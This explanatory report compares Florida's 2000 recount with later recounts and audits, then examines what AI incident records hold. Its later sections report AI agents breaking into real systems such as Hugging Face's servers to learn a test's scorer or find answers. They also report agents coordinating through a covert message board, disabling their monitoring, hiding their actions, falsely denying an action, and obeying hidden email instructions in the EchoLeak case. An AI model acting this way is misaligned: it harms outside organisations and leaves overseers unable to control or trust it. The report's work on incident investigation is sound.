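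Of two replies to FAIR, the better is that the country had spent a year arguing about whether the US Supreme Court had decided the election, and the stopped recount was the scenario most relevant to that question. The other is that the newspapers had never set out to name the rightful winner. *Final Florida recount favors Bush* (Indiana Daily Student, 2001) describes the project's goal this way, and *Reports From Our Fellows Archives* (Fessenden and Cauchon) includes Fessenden's statement that the goal was a database for journalists and political scientists. This is hard to square with a headline like "Recount: Bush".

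Some critics claimed more than the data support. Steven Freeman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and the journalist Joel Bleifuss concluded that Gore would have won a recount of all uncounted ballots under any standard. That holds for the margins the newspapers published, but Bush won half of the 24 combinations of rules that Elhauge counted. Lance deHaven-Smith, a professor of public policy at Florida State University, suggested that many or most overvotes had a candidate's name both marked and written in, but reviewers could recover a vote from only about 3% of overvotes. He has also argued that Gore would have won a recount of undervotes alone under the most reasonable readings of the Florida court's order, but Bush wins that recount by 430 votes in the consortium's reconstruction.

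The New Republic and Parry both wrote that the newspapers had wrongly assumed a recount limited to undervotes. This is true of the 430-vote result, but the 493-vote result already includes overvotes from some counties, and Bush does better in it. Neither result reflects an order from Lewis to every county.

The Wall Street Journal's editorial page claimed that the review vindicated *Bush v. Gore*. The New Republic answered persuasively that nobody knew in December 2000 who would win the recount, so the result can't show whether the justices were right to stop it. That depends on whether they applied the law correctly, and a Bush lead found a year later does not excuse them if they misapplied it.

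### Final and correct

Bush's press secretary, Ari Fleischer, dismissed the consortium's review by saying that the voters had settled the election a year earlier. A stronger version of this view is that winning an election means being declared the winner, so a certified winner cannot be the wrong one.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues against a similar claim, that the law is whatever courts say it is. He imagines a game whose players first keep score themselves by following a scoring rule, then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. This settles arguments, but the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer is supposed to apply it. If the scorer misses a goal, the ruling is wrong even though it stands.

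Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. In that game it makes no sense to call a ruling mistaken. To claim that no fact exists beyond the official result is to treat an election like scorer's discretion.

Florida law did not treat the certified total as correct by definition. It let Gore contest the result, and nobody could win such a case if the certified total could not be wrong. The total was final, but it mistakenly left out the 512 properly marked ballots that Orange County's scanners rejected.

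Hart also thought that rules have a settled core and an uncertain edge, and that officials have discretion at the edge. A ballot on which the voter filled in a candidate's oval and also wrote in that candidate's name falls in the core of Florida's "clear indication" standard, while a lone dimple is nearer the edge. Before a canvassing board ruled on such a dimple, there may have been no fact about whether it was a legal vote. So one can say that officials were wrong about particular ballots without believing that the law fixed a single correct total for the state.

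### Was it a tie?

Others think the vote was so close that it was effectively a tie. Mark Seibel of the Miami Herald said in PBS's *The Media Recount* that the newspapers were "probably dealing with an unknowable", because every total under discussion fell within the margin of error. In FactCheck.org's *When the votes were recounted in Florida, who won the 2000 presidential election?*, Jackson also concludes that a full official recount could have gone either way. Even Gore's largest published lead, 171 votes, is about 0.003% of the votes cast. On this view, neither side has grounds to say the other's candidate lost, and Florida needed an accepted way to choose a winner more than it needed another count.

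This argument is strong for valid votes, because a different agreement rule or a few hundred overseas ballots of disputed legality can reverse the result. But one candidate may still have had more votes even if we can't tell which, just as one of two runners may have finished ahead even if the photograph is too blurred to show it.

The argument is stronger where the law was unsettled. Boards had to decide how to treat dimples, corrected write-ins and unusual optical marks, and reasonable decisions on all of these could probably have produced either winner. Examining the ballots more closely would not settle the result there, because some of the rules for what counted as a vote had not been set. The argument does not extend to what voters intended, since estimates put Gore ahead by thousands of votes on that question.

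## When a later count can settle an election

Closeness alone does not explain why people still argue about Florida. In 2008 the Democrat Al Franken won a US Senate seat in Minnesota by 312 votes out of about 2.9 million, a margin of 0.011%, compared with Bush's 0.009% in Florida. Franken's race also went through a long recount and a lawsuit, but hardly anyone disputes the result now.

A later count can correct or confirm a result if it meets four conditions:

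- Officials fix the counting rule, the set of ballots and the agreement rule before anyone knows which candidate they favour.
- The set of ballots is complete, and nobody has been able to alter it since the election.
- Disputed ballots get an open ruling, so that both sides can see the ballot and the reason.
- The errors that remain are smaller than the margin.

The recount that the US Supreme Court stopped failed the first and third of these tests because the counties had no common counting rule and observers could not object. The consortium was far more careful, but it had no authority to choose one rule.

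### Minnesota's Senate recount

In the official count, the Republican incumbent, Norm Coleman, led Franken by 215 votes. State law required a hand recount of every ballot, including those the machines had read without trouble. Minnesota voters marked paper ballots, so there were no chads, and state election law already had rules for reading many kinds of faulty marks. For example, if a voter had marked two names and tried to erase one, the vote went to the other.

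Observers from both campaigns could challenge a local official's reading of any ballot. They challenged more than 6,600 and later withdrew most of the challenges. The State Canvassing Board, made up of the secretary of state and four judges, ruled on the rest in public in December 2008, almost always unanimously. News organisations put images of the ballots online, so anyone could compare the rulings with the marks. After the rulings, Franken led by 49 votes. Officials then counted 933 absentee ballots that they had wrongly rejected, which raised his lead to 225. It reached 312 after a trial court ordered them to count several hundred more. The Minnesota Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result on 30 June 2009, almost eight months after the election, and Coleman conceded.

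Minnesota did not meet the conditions perfectly. Minneapolis lost more than 130 ballots from one precinct, so the board used the election-night machine total there. That was reasonable because the machine had read those ballots before they disappeared. Using the machine total gained Franken a net 46 votes, too few to change the final result. In Florida, the machines had recorded no vote on the missing ballots, so the election-night totals could not replace them.

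Coleman also argued, citing *Bush v. Gore*, that some counties had been stricter than others about which absentee ballots to accept. The court replied that Minnesota's statute set one clear standard, and that applying it unevenly was unconstitutional only if the discrimination was deliberate. Local variation mattered less in Minnesota than in Florida because Minnesota officials were departing from a known rule, whereas Florida's boards had to make up their own.

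### How much two counts usually differ

A large count usually differs slightly from the previous one because of human and machine errors, according to FairVote's *A Survey and Analysis of Statewide Election Recounts, 2000–2015*. The table shows how far the winning margin moved in five cases. The Wisconsin figures come from *Learning from Recounts* (Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, 2018), which covers a 2011 election to the state's supreme court and the 2016 presidential election.

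| Election | Earlier margin | Later margin | Change | Change as a share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 2000, automatic recount | Bush by 1,784 | Bush by 327 | 1,457 | 0.024% |
| Wisconsin 2011 | Prosser by 7,316 | Prosser by 7,004 | 312 | 0.021% |
| Minnesota 2008, including added absentee ballots | Coleman by 215 | Franken by 312 | 527 | 0.018% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona, 2020 | Biden by 45,109 | Biden by 45,469 | 360 | 0.017% |
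| Wisconsin 2016 | Trump by 22,617 | Trump by 22,748 | 131 | 0.004% |

Four of these five changes are larger, as a share of the vote, than Bush's certified margin. In an election the size of Florida's, a shift like Wisconsin's in 2011 would equal about 1,240 votes, and one like Wisconsin's in 2016 about 260. An ordinary recount of Florida could therefore have changed the winner even without any dispute about dimpled ballots.

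But these shifts mostly show how far to trust a hurried first count. The fourth condition depends on the error left in the last count. Minnesota's recount moved the margin by more than Franken's final lead, and the result was still convincing because by then the board and the courts had dealt with the disputed ballots one by one.

The change in the margin also leaves out most individual mistakes because they cancel out. If a candidate loses three votes in one precinct and gains three in another, the statewide total stays the same although six votes moved. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore added up the sizes of the differences for each candidate in each reporting unit, which is one or more precincts. For candidates printed on the ballot, this gave an error rate of 0.18% in 2011 and 0.17% in 2016. The 2016 rate corresponds to 5,071 votes, but the margin changed by only 131 votes. In Florida,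 the same rate would mean about 10,000 votes, roughly 19 times Bush's lead. Even these rates are minimums, since opposite mistakes within one reporting unit still cancel out.

Hand counting is not always more accurate than scanning. In the Wisconsin counties that did their whole 2016 recount by hand, the recount differed from the first count by 0.12% where scanners had done the first count and by 0.24% where people had. An earlier study of New Hampshire, which Ansolabehere and colleagues cite, found differences of 0.95% for scanners and 1.98% for hand counts. But people can read some ballots that scanners can't. In the Wisconsin city of Marinette, the recount found hundreds of absentee ballots marked in ways that cause scanning problems, such as in red ink.

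Ansolabehere and colleagues think that most of the differences came from clerical slips, such as copying a total wrongly, although they could not reliably distinguish these from machine errors in their data. Such slips can be large. In 2011, a data-entry error left out all the votes from the city of Brookfield, and correcting it before the recount gained David Prosser about 7,500 votes.

All these error rates assume the recount is correct, which is not always safe. In 2016, 15 of Wisconsin's 72 counties reported no votes for unregistered write-in candidates in either the original count or the recount. Most likely they never counted such votes, and their two totals agreed because both left them out.

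### Arizona's private review

In 2021 the Republican leaders of Arizona's Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity company that had never audited an election, to recount almost 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County by hand. Joe Biden had won the county, which includes Phoenix, in the 2020 presidential election. County officials had already checked a sample of ballots by hand, with counters from both parties, and found no discrepancies.

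Election experts criticised the review from the start. The company changed its procedures after counting had begun. Its counters initially used blue pens, which could add marks that a scanner would read as votes. Some workers looked for bamboo fibres in the paper because of a rumour that somebody had flown in ballots from Asia. Groups that disputed Biden's victory paid for most of the work. In September 2021 the company reported that Biden had won the county by 360 more votes than in the official count.

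This result is some evidence that the official count was right, mainly because the people who paid for the review had hoped for a different result. But it adds little to the county's own checks, since a sloppy count can also come close to the right total by luck. If the company had reported a Trump win, nobody could have told whether the company or the county had made the mistake. A recount with weak procedures can't overturn a better-documented result, so this one could not have settled the dispute in its sponsors' favor.

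### Checking a random sample

A full hand count is slow, and most elections are not close enough to need one. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly chosen paper ballots until there is strong evidence that the announced winner really won, continuing to a full hand count if necessary. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) contrasts this with audits that look for any error. Officials running that kind of audit will usually find an error and be unsure what to do about it. At Wisconsin's error rate, a sample of 2,000 ballots would contain about three mistakes, even if the right candidate had won easily.

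*SOBA* (2011) defines an audit's risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit will correct at least 95% of wrong results on average. The 5% applies only if the announced winner actually lost, so it is not the chance that a particular winner is the wrong one.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes a deliberately trivial procedure that meets the definition. With a risk limit of 5%, officials could roll a 20-sided die, accept the result if it lands on 1, and count every ballot by hand otherwise. They would correct a wrong result 95% of the time, but the hand counts would be enormously expensive.

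A practical audit draws ballots one at a time. Suppose the machines report that Ann beat Bob by 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.2 (Ann's reported share divided by one half) for each ballot they draw for Ann, and by 0.8 for each ballot they draw for Bob. They stop and accept the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

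If the race was a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, and smaller still if Bob won. After 100 ballots with 63 for Ann, the score would be about 25 and the audit would already have ended. With 60 for Ann, the score would be about 7.5, and the auditors would draw more ballots. If Ann really has 60% of the vote, they will need about 150 ballots on average, whether the electorate is 10,000 people or 10 million.

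The sample size depends much more on the margin than on the number of voters. Halving a small margin roughly quadruples the required sample. For Bush's lead over Gore, the same method would need about 700 million draws, more than 100 times the number of ballots cast in Florida. In practice, the auditors would have to count every ballot by hand, and they would then face the same argument about dimples and overvotes. In a risk-limiting audit, the "correct" outcome is defined as whatever a perfectly accurate hand count would show, so somebody has to set the counting rule first.

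Some US states require these audits before officials certify a result, according to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which also describes an audit of Rhode Island's 2021 elections.

### When the paper itself is in doubt

A random sample can only show what is on the paper. Suppose Ann won by 5,200 votes to 4,800, but somebody hacked the machines to report a win for Bob and, before the audit, replaced 500 of Ann's ballots with ballots for Bob. The paper now shows Bob ahead by 5,300 to 4,700. A flawless audit would probably confirm Bob's win, and a full hand count certainly would. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters would not expose the swap, because the total is still 10,000. Only the seals on the boxes and the records of who had access to them could reveal it.

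This is why the computer scientist David Wagner and the statistician Philip Stark proposed "evidence-based elections" in 2012. Officials, in their view, should produce evidence that the right candidate won, and not simply use equipment that somebody has certified. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarises the proposal in three parts:

- The voting system must be strongly software-independent. This means that a software fault can't change the result without leaving detectable evidence, and that officials can then correct the result without holding the election again. Paper ballots that voters have checked can provide this.
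- A compliance audit checks whether officials protected the ballots well enough for a full hand count to be meaningful.
- A risk-limiting audit then checks the announced result against those ballots.

The compliance audit needs to come first because a risk-limiting audit relies on it. NORC's check of ballot numbers in Florida was part of a compliance audit, but by then nobody could restore the missing ballots.

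### The Fulton County ballots

A dispute can continue after repeated counts, as it has over Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Georgia counted its 2020 presidential votes three times, once by hand, and Biden won each time. His final margin was 11,779 votes out of about five million, or more than 0.2%, which is about ten times the largest shift in the table above. Trump still says that fraud in Fulton County cost him the state, but courts and officials have found no evidence of enough fraud to change the outcome.

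On 28 January 2026 the FBI seized more than 600 boxes of the county's 2020 election records under a search warrant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Pitts v. United States of America* (2026). KSL's *Trump administration can keep 2020 election ballots seized from Georgia, judge rules* reports that investigators alleged some digital images of ballots were missing and some absentee ballots seemed never to have been folded. Neither allegation establishes that a vote was false. The 2020 hand count used paper ballots, so a missing image would not have affected it. An absentee ballot may have no folds because officials copy damaged ballots onto fresh ones.

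The county asked for its records back. On 6 May Judge J. P. Boulee refused, although he wrote that the seizure was "certainly not perfect". By July the FBI had assigned 260 analysts to record checks, according to an internal memo described in *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia’s 2020 election* (Groves, 2026). *Trump’s FBI is still probing Fulton County’s 2020 election results* (Mock, 2026) reports that on 20 November agents interviewed Richard Barron, who ran the county's elections in 2020.

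Georgia's State Election Board is also seeking the records. On 24 November a county judge ordered Fulton County to give the board a digital copy, but paused the order a day later while the county appeals, according to ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026). The investigation was still open in late November, and the reporting describes record checks and interviews but no new count of the votes.

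If investigators counted the ballots again, a different total would be hard to interpret. The ballots have left the county's custody, and the agency holding them answers to a president who was one of the two candidates. That doesn't mean anyone has tampered with them, but anyone relying on a new total would have to rule out tampering, for example by comparing the paper ballots with images made in 2020. The county's current digital copy is a weaker check because the federal government made it after taking the ballots. The 2020 hand count is better evidence because officials did it within weeks of the election, while the counties still held their ballots.

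### How Florida later defined a vote

Florida rewrote its election law in May 2001, before the consortium had published its results. Gibson and Wheeler describe the changes in a study for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The statute's standard is now a "clear indication on the ballot that the voter has made a definite choice" rather than the voter's intent.

The new wording alone would not have settled many arguments about dimples. A more important change requires the state to write specific rules for each voting system on which marks show a definite choice. Those rules cannot require perfectly marked ballots or include a vague clause that accepts any other clear mark.

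The legislature also banned punch cards and required counties to count ballots at the polling place, on equipment that can warn voters about overvotes and undervotes. If a machine recount leaves a margin of 0.25% or less, the state now orders a hand recount of the overvotes and undervotes, unless there are too few of them to change the result or the losing candidate waives it. In an election the size of Florida's in 2000, 0.25% would be about 15,000 votes. Under this rule, Gore would not have had to choose four counties to recount, and Judge Lewis would not have had to decide whether overvotes counted.

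Florida did not adopt risk-limiting audits. Counties may instead hand count one randomly chosen race in 1% to 2% of precincts, however close the race was, and they do this after certifying the result.

The law also gives deadlines priority over completeness, so if a county sends its recount in late, the state uses the county's earlier total. In 2018, Palm Beach County missed the machine-recount deadline after its ageing machines overheated, and Broward County sent its new totals two minutes late. The state kept both counties' first totals for that stage. Gibson and Wheeler still call that year's three statewide recounts efficient.

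## What AI incident records contain and leave out

The Florida reviewers worked from one kind of evidence, marked ballots, and public officials held the originals. An AI incident usually leaves several kinds of evidence, and the company whose system caused it often holds most of them. Many recent incidents involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision by running commands, browsing websites and using other software. The incident record is everything anyone keeps about an incident, including logs, transcripts, messages and written reports.

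Suppose a shop asks an agent to delete duplicate entries from its customer database. The agent deletes 4,000 entries and tells the shop that it removed only duplicates, but 300 of the entries belonged to customers who merely had the same name as someone else.

The transcript, the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, contains the shop's request, the delete command and the database's reply that 4,000 entries are gone. Someone who read only the agent's closing message would think the job had gone well. The transcript may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, which might show that the agent treated matching names as proof of a duplicate. The database's log records when the deletion happened and which account made it, but if two agents share that account, the log can't show which one was responsible. Investigators would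 need a backup to discover that 300 of the deleted entries were not duplicates.

| Record | Who or what makes it | Who can alter or withhold it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Software run by the developer or by whoever operates the agent | The operator | Effects outside the session, or how training led to the behaviour |
| Chain of thought | The model, as it works | The developer | Reasoning that the model did not write down |
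| Log of actions | The tools the agent uses | The operator, or an agent with enough access | Why the agent acted |
| Infrastructure log | Servers, networks and security tools | The company that runs them, or an intruder | The agent's instructions |
| Victim's log | The affected organisation's systems | The victim, or an intruder | What happened before the agent arrived |
| User-held chat | The chat service, with a copy open to the user | The user, the user's family and the service | Conversations that somebody deleted or left out |
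| Company report | Employees, after the event | The company | Evidence that the company chose not to include |
| The system's own account | The model, during or after the task | The model's operator | Whether the account is true |

### Transcripts and logs

A transcript is usually the best place to start, because it shows what the model received and what it did. But even a complete transcript can mislead a reader about the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers without permission during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A reader who relied on those instructions would think the targets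 were invented. To establish that the targets were real, an investigator has to check the addresses in the transcript or the network's records.

Anthropic also had trouble finding all the relevant transcripts. It first scanned about 141,000 from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to search for these transcripts had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August 2026 while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Like a recount limited to undervotes, the first scan covered only some of the relevant records.

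The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This makes a fifth incident much less likely, at least among the transcripts that Anthropic kept. But the first stage would have excluded a transcript with no recognisable address, and if Claude tends to misread some kind of behaviour as harmless, giving it more transcripts will not correct that.

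The developer does not always make the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 43 tests of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of them the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, as the institute reported on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, on the same day as a further independent report. When two organisations examine the same runs, each is more likely to catch something the other left out. But neither Anthropic nor the institute is neutral, because Anthropic built the model and the institute had deliberately given it internet access, which the institute no longer does in such tests.

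The chain of thought is the part of a transcript most likely to contain a stated reason for the model's actions, though the stated reason may not be the real one. Developers can also affect what it contains through training, without editing any files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research showing that if developers penalise a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it may learn to hide the behaviour. The stored text is then authentic and complete, but less useful to an investigator.

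Logs of actions and infrastructure fill some of the gaps. A browser agent's transcript, for example, may consist of screenshots, which may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Security tools can also record trouble that the people running the agents haven't noticed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The alert was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Such an alert is good evidence of what a company could have known, but it doesn't show that anyone understood it at the time.

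Logs are weaker evidence if the agent could have changed them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, and that some agents tried to hide what they had done. A second copy of the logs that the agent's account cannot write to would remove much of this doubt.

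### Evidence that victims and users hold

An affected organisation's logs are valuable because the developer cannot edit them. Hugging Face's forensic analysis identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. But such logs cover only what reached the organisation's systems, so they cannot show what task the agents were working on or what they did elsewhere.

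Outsiders sometimes find an episode that the developer has not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public. Some of the pages were gone, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They might have found nothing on a website that does not keep old versions of its pages.

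A lawsuit over a fatal car crash shows why a second copy matters. In 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. In the lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it could not find key crash data from the car. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. That month a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. If the car's computer had been destroyed, the plaintiffs would have had little way to show that Tesla ever received the data.

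In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides had the chats but disagreed about what they showed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT and argued that it had encouraged him. OpenAI responded in November that the quoted passages were selective and needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a long series of conversations can contain both many suggestions to seek help and passages that did harm. Choosing excerpts is a little like choosing which set of ballots to count, and the public cannot check either side's choice while the full transcripts are sealed.

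### The agent's account and the company's account

An agent's description of its own work is easy to obtain but may be wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October 2026 disclosure that an agent had falsely denied an action to a user. OpenAI must have had other evidence of what the agent did to know that the denial was false. Such a statement is good evidence of what the user was told but poor evidence of what happened, though investigators can still use it to find files or commands worth checking.

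Company reports draw on far more material, but employees decide what to include. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a list of key technical events and a plan to prevent a repeat. Unlike METR's report on the same attack, it quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also argues that safeguards it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but outsiders would need both the transcripts and the safeguards to test it.

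Outside reviewers can reach a different view when they see unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contained examples withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

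Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and made no redactions. But the reviewers worked only from the company's report, so they could not look for any evidence its staff omitted.

In November METR published a different kind of assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much better access this time, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement, although they can't check it. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several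 plausible interpretations.

### What investigators need

The information an investigator should ask for depends on the possible causes of the incident. Ezell and colleagues divide these causes into three groups. System factors include training data and the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

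They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described the attack. But the notices do not show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documents describing Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

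Even perfect transcripts would not explain some incidents. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users excessively. Anyone could see the flattery in the conversations, but the likely cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI said only that these changes "may have played a part". To investigate an incident like this, outsiders need a log of what the developer changed in each version.

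Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should report at once and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report should identify the exact model version and the tools involved, and include activity logs with private information removed. The company should keep complete, timestamped inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, as well as the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. Investigators may also want to rerun the incident, which requires the same model, software and settings.

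After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked for independent researchers to have more access. According to The Decoder, it wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper study, they could remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

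Public databases of AI incidents contain almost none of this, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still "nascent" in AI safety. One method it covers uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. This may help investigators decide where to look, but it cannot recover logs missing from the reports.

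Companies may also delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored unless the law required it. There are good privacy reasons for these limits. But Anthropic found its January incident in August, about seven months later, and could do so only because it still had the test transcripts, which would have been deleted under a 30-day limit.

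### Duties to report and duties to preserve evidence

US election officials must keep ballots and other records from federal elections for 22 months, even if nobody disputes the result. AI law has few rules like this. Most of the new duties require a company to report incidents to an authority, which it can do even after the raw evidence is gone.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general rule on keeping logs, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and both their providers and the organisations using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December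 2027 for systems of this kind.

Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind many agents. Since 2 August 2025 their providers have had to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act sets no minimum period for keeping these models' transcripts. A draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, would have had companies report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Companies may be able to reconstruct little if the transcripts no longer exist. Companies that sign the final code agree to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but this does not help with evidence lost before anyone gathered it.

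California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires a developer that redacts a safety document it must publish to keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover the transcripts behind the document.

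SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent filling a dormant wiki with posts would probably not qualify. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of that sort, although the EU AI Act might. OpenAI has said it will publish a voluntary framework for disclosing them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that expanding the existing laws would be a more durable solution.

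Voluntary guidance on preserving evidence is limited too. In its *Misalignment monitoring* documentation, OpenAI advises businesses that build on its models to preserve certain records when its monitoring stops an agent. These are the relevant request and response identifiers, tool calls and application records, but businesses are to preserve them "according to your data handling policies". A business whose policy is to delete such records after a week could follow this advice and still lose them. The monitoring also runs after the fact, so an agent may have completed an action before anyone flags it.

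In the United States, litigation can create a stronger duty to keep records. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and courts can order it to preserve more. In May 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations under that order after September 2025. Such orders can preserve records only if someone learns of the harm and sues before the company deletes them on its ordinary schedule.

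## Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face from agents' transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and alone, but they could all install software from the same internal store, Artifactory. By 8 July some were using it as a message board and a route to the internet. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, apparently hoping to learn how the test's scorer worked or to find answers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI.

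In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events from the agents' transcripts and messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. They concluded that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

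### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. What they could conclude changed with each visit.

On the first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had to split up to post. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

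On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of broader datasets that would settle this, and said they were willing to publish without them if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the full data would have taken much longer, and invited them back to work on what they already had.

The investigators therefore used the same 285 or so transcripts on their second visit, on 5 and 6 August. With more time, they decoded many of the shared files, estimated when each action happened and began matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They could now describe the kinds of messages on the board and how agents reasoned about whether the attack was ethical. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been.

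They also learned that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it reveals little about agents that used the board for something else. It also can't show what share of the agents on the board joined the attack, because the search was more likely to find those that did.

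A check of the data suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of that activity, and offered a more complete set.

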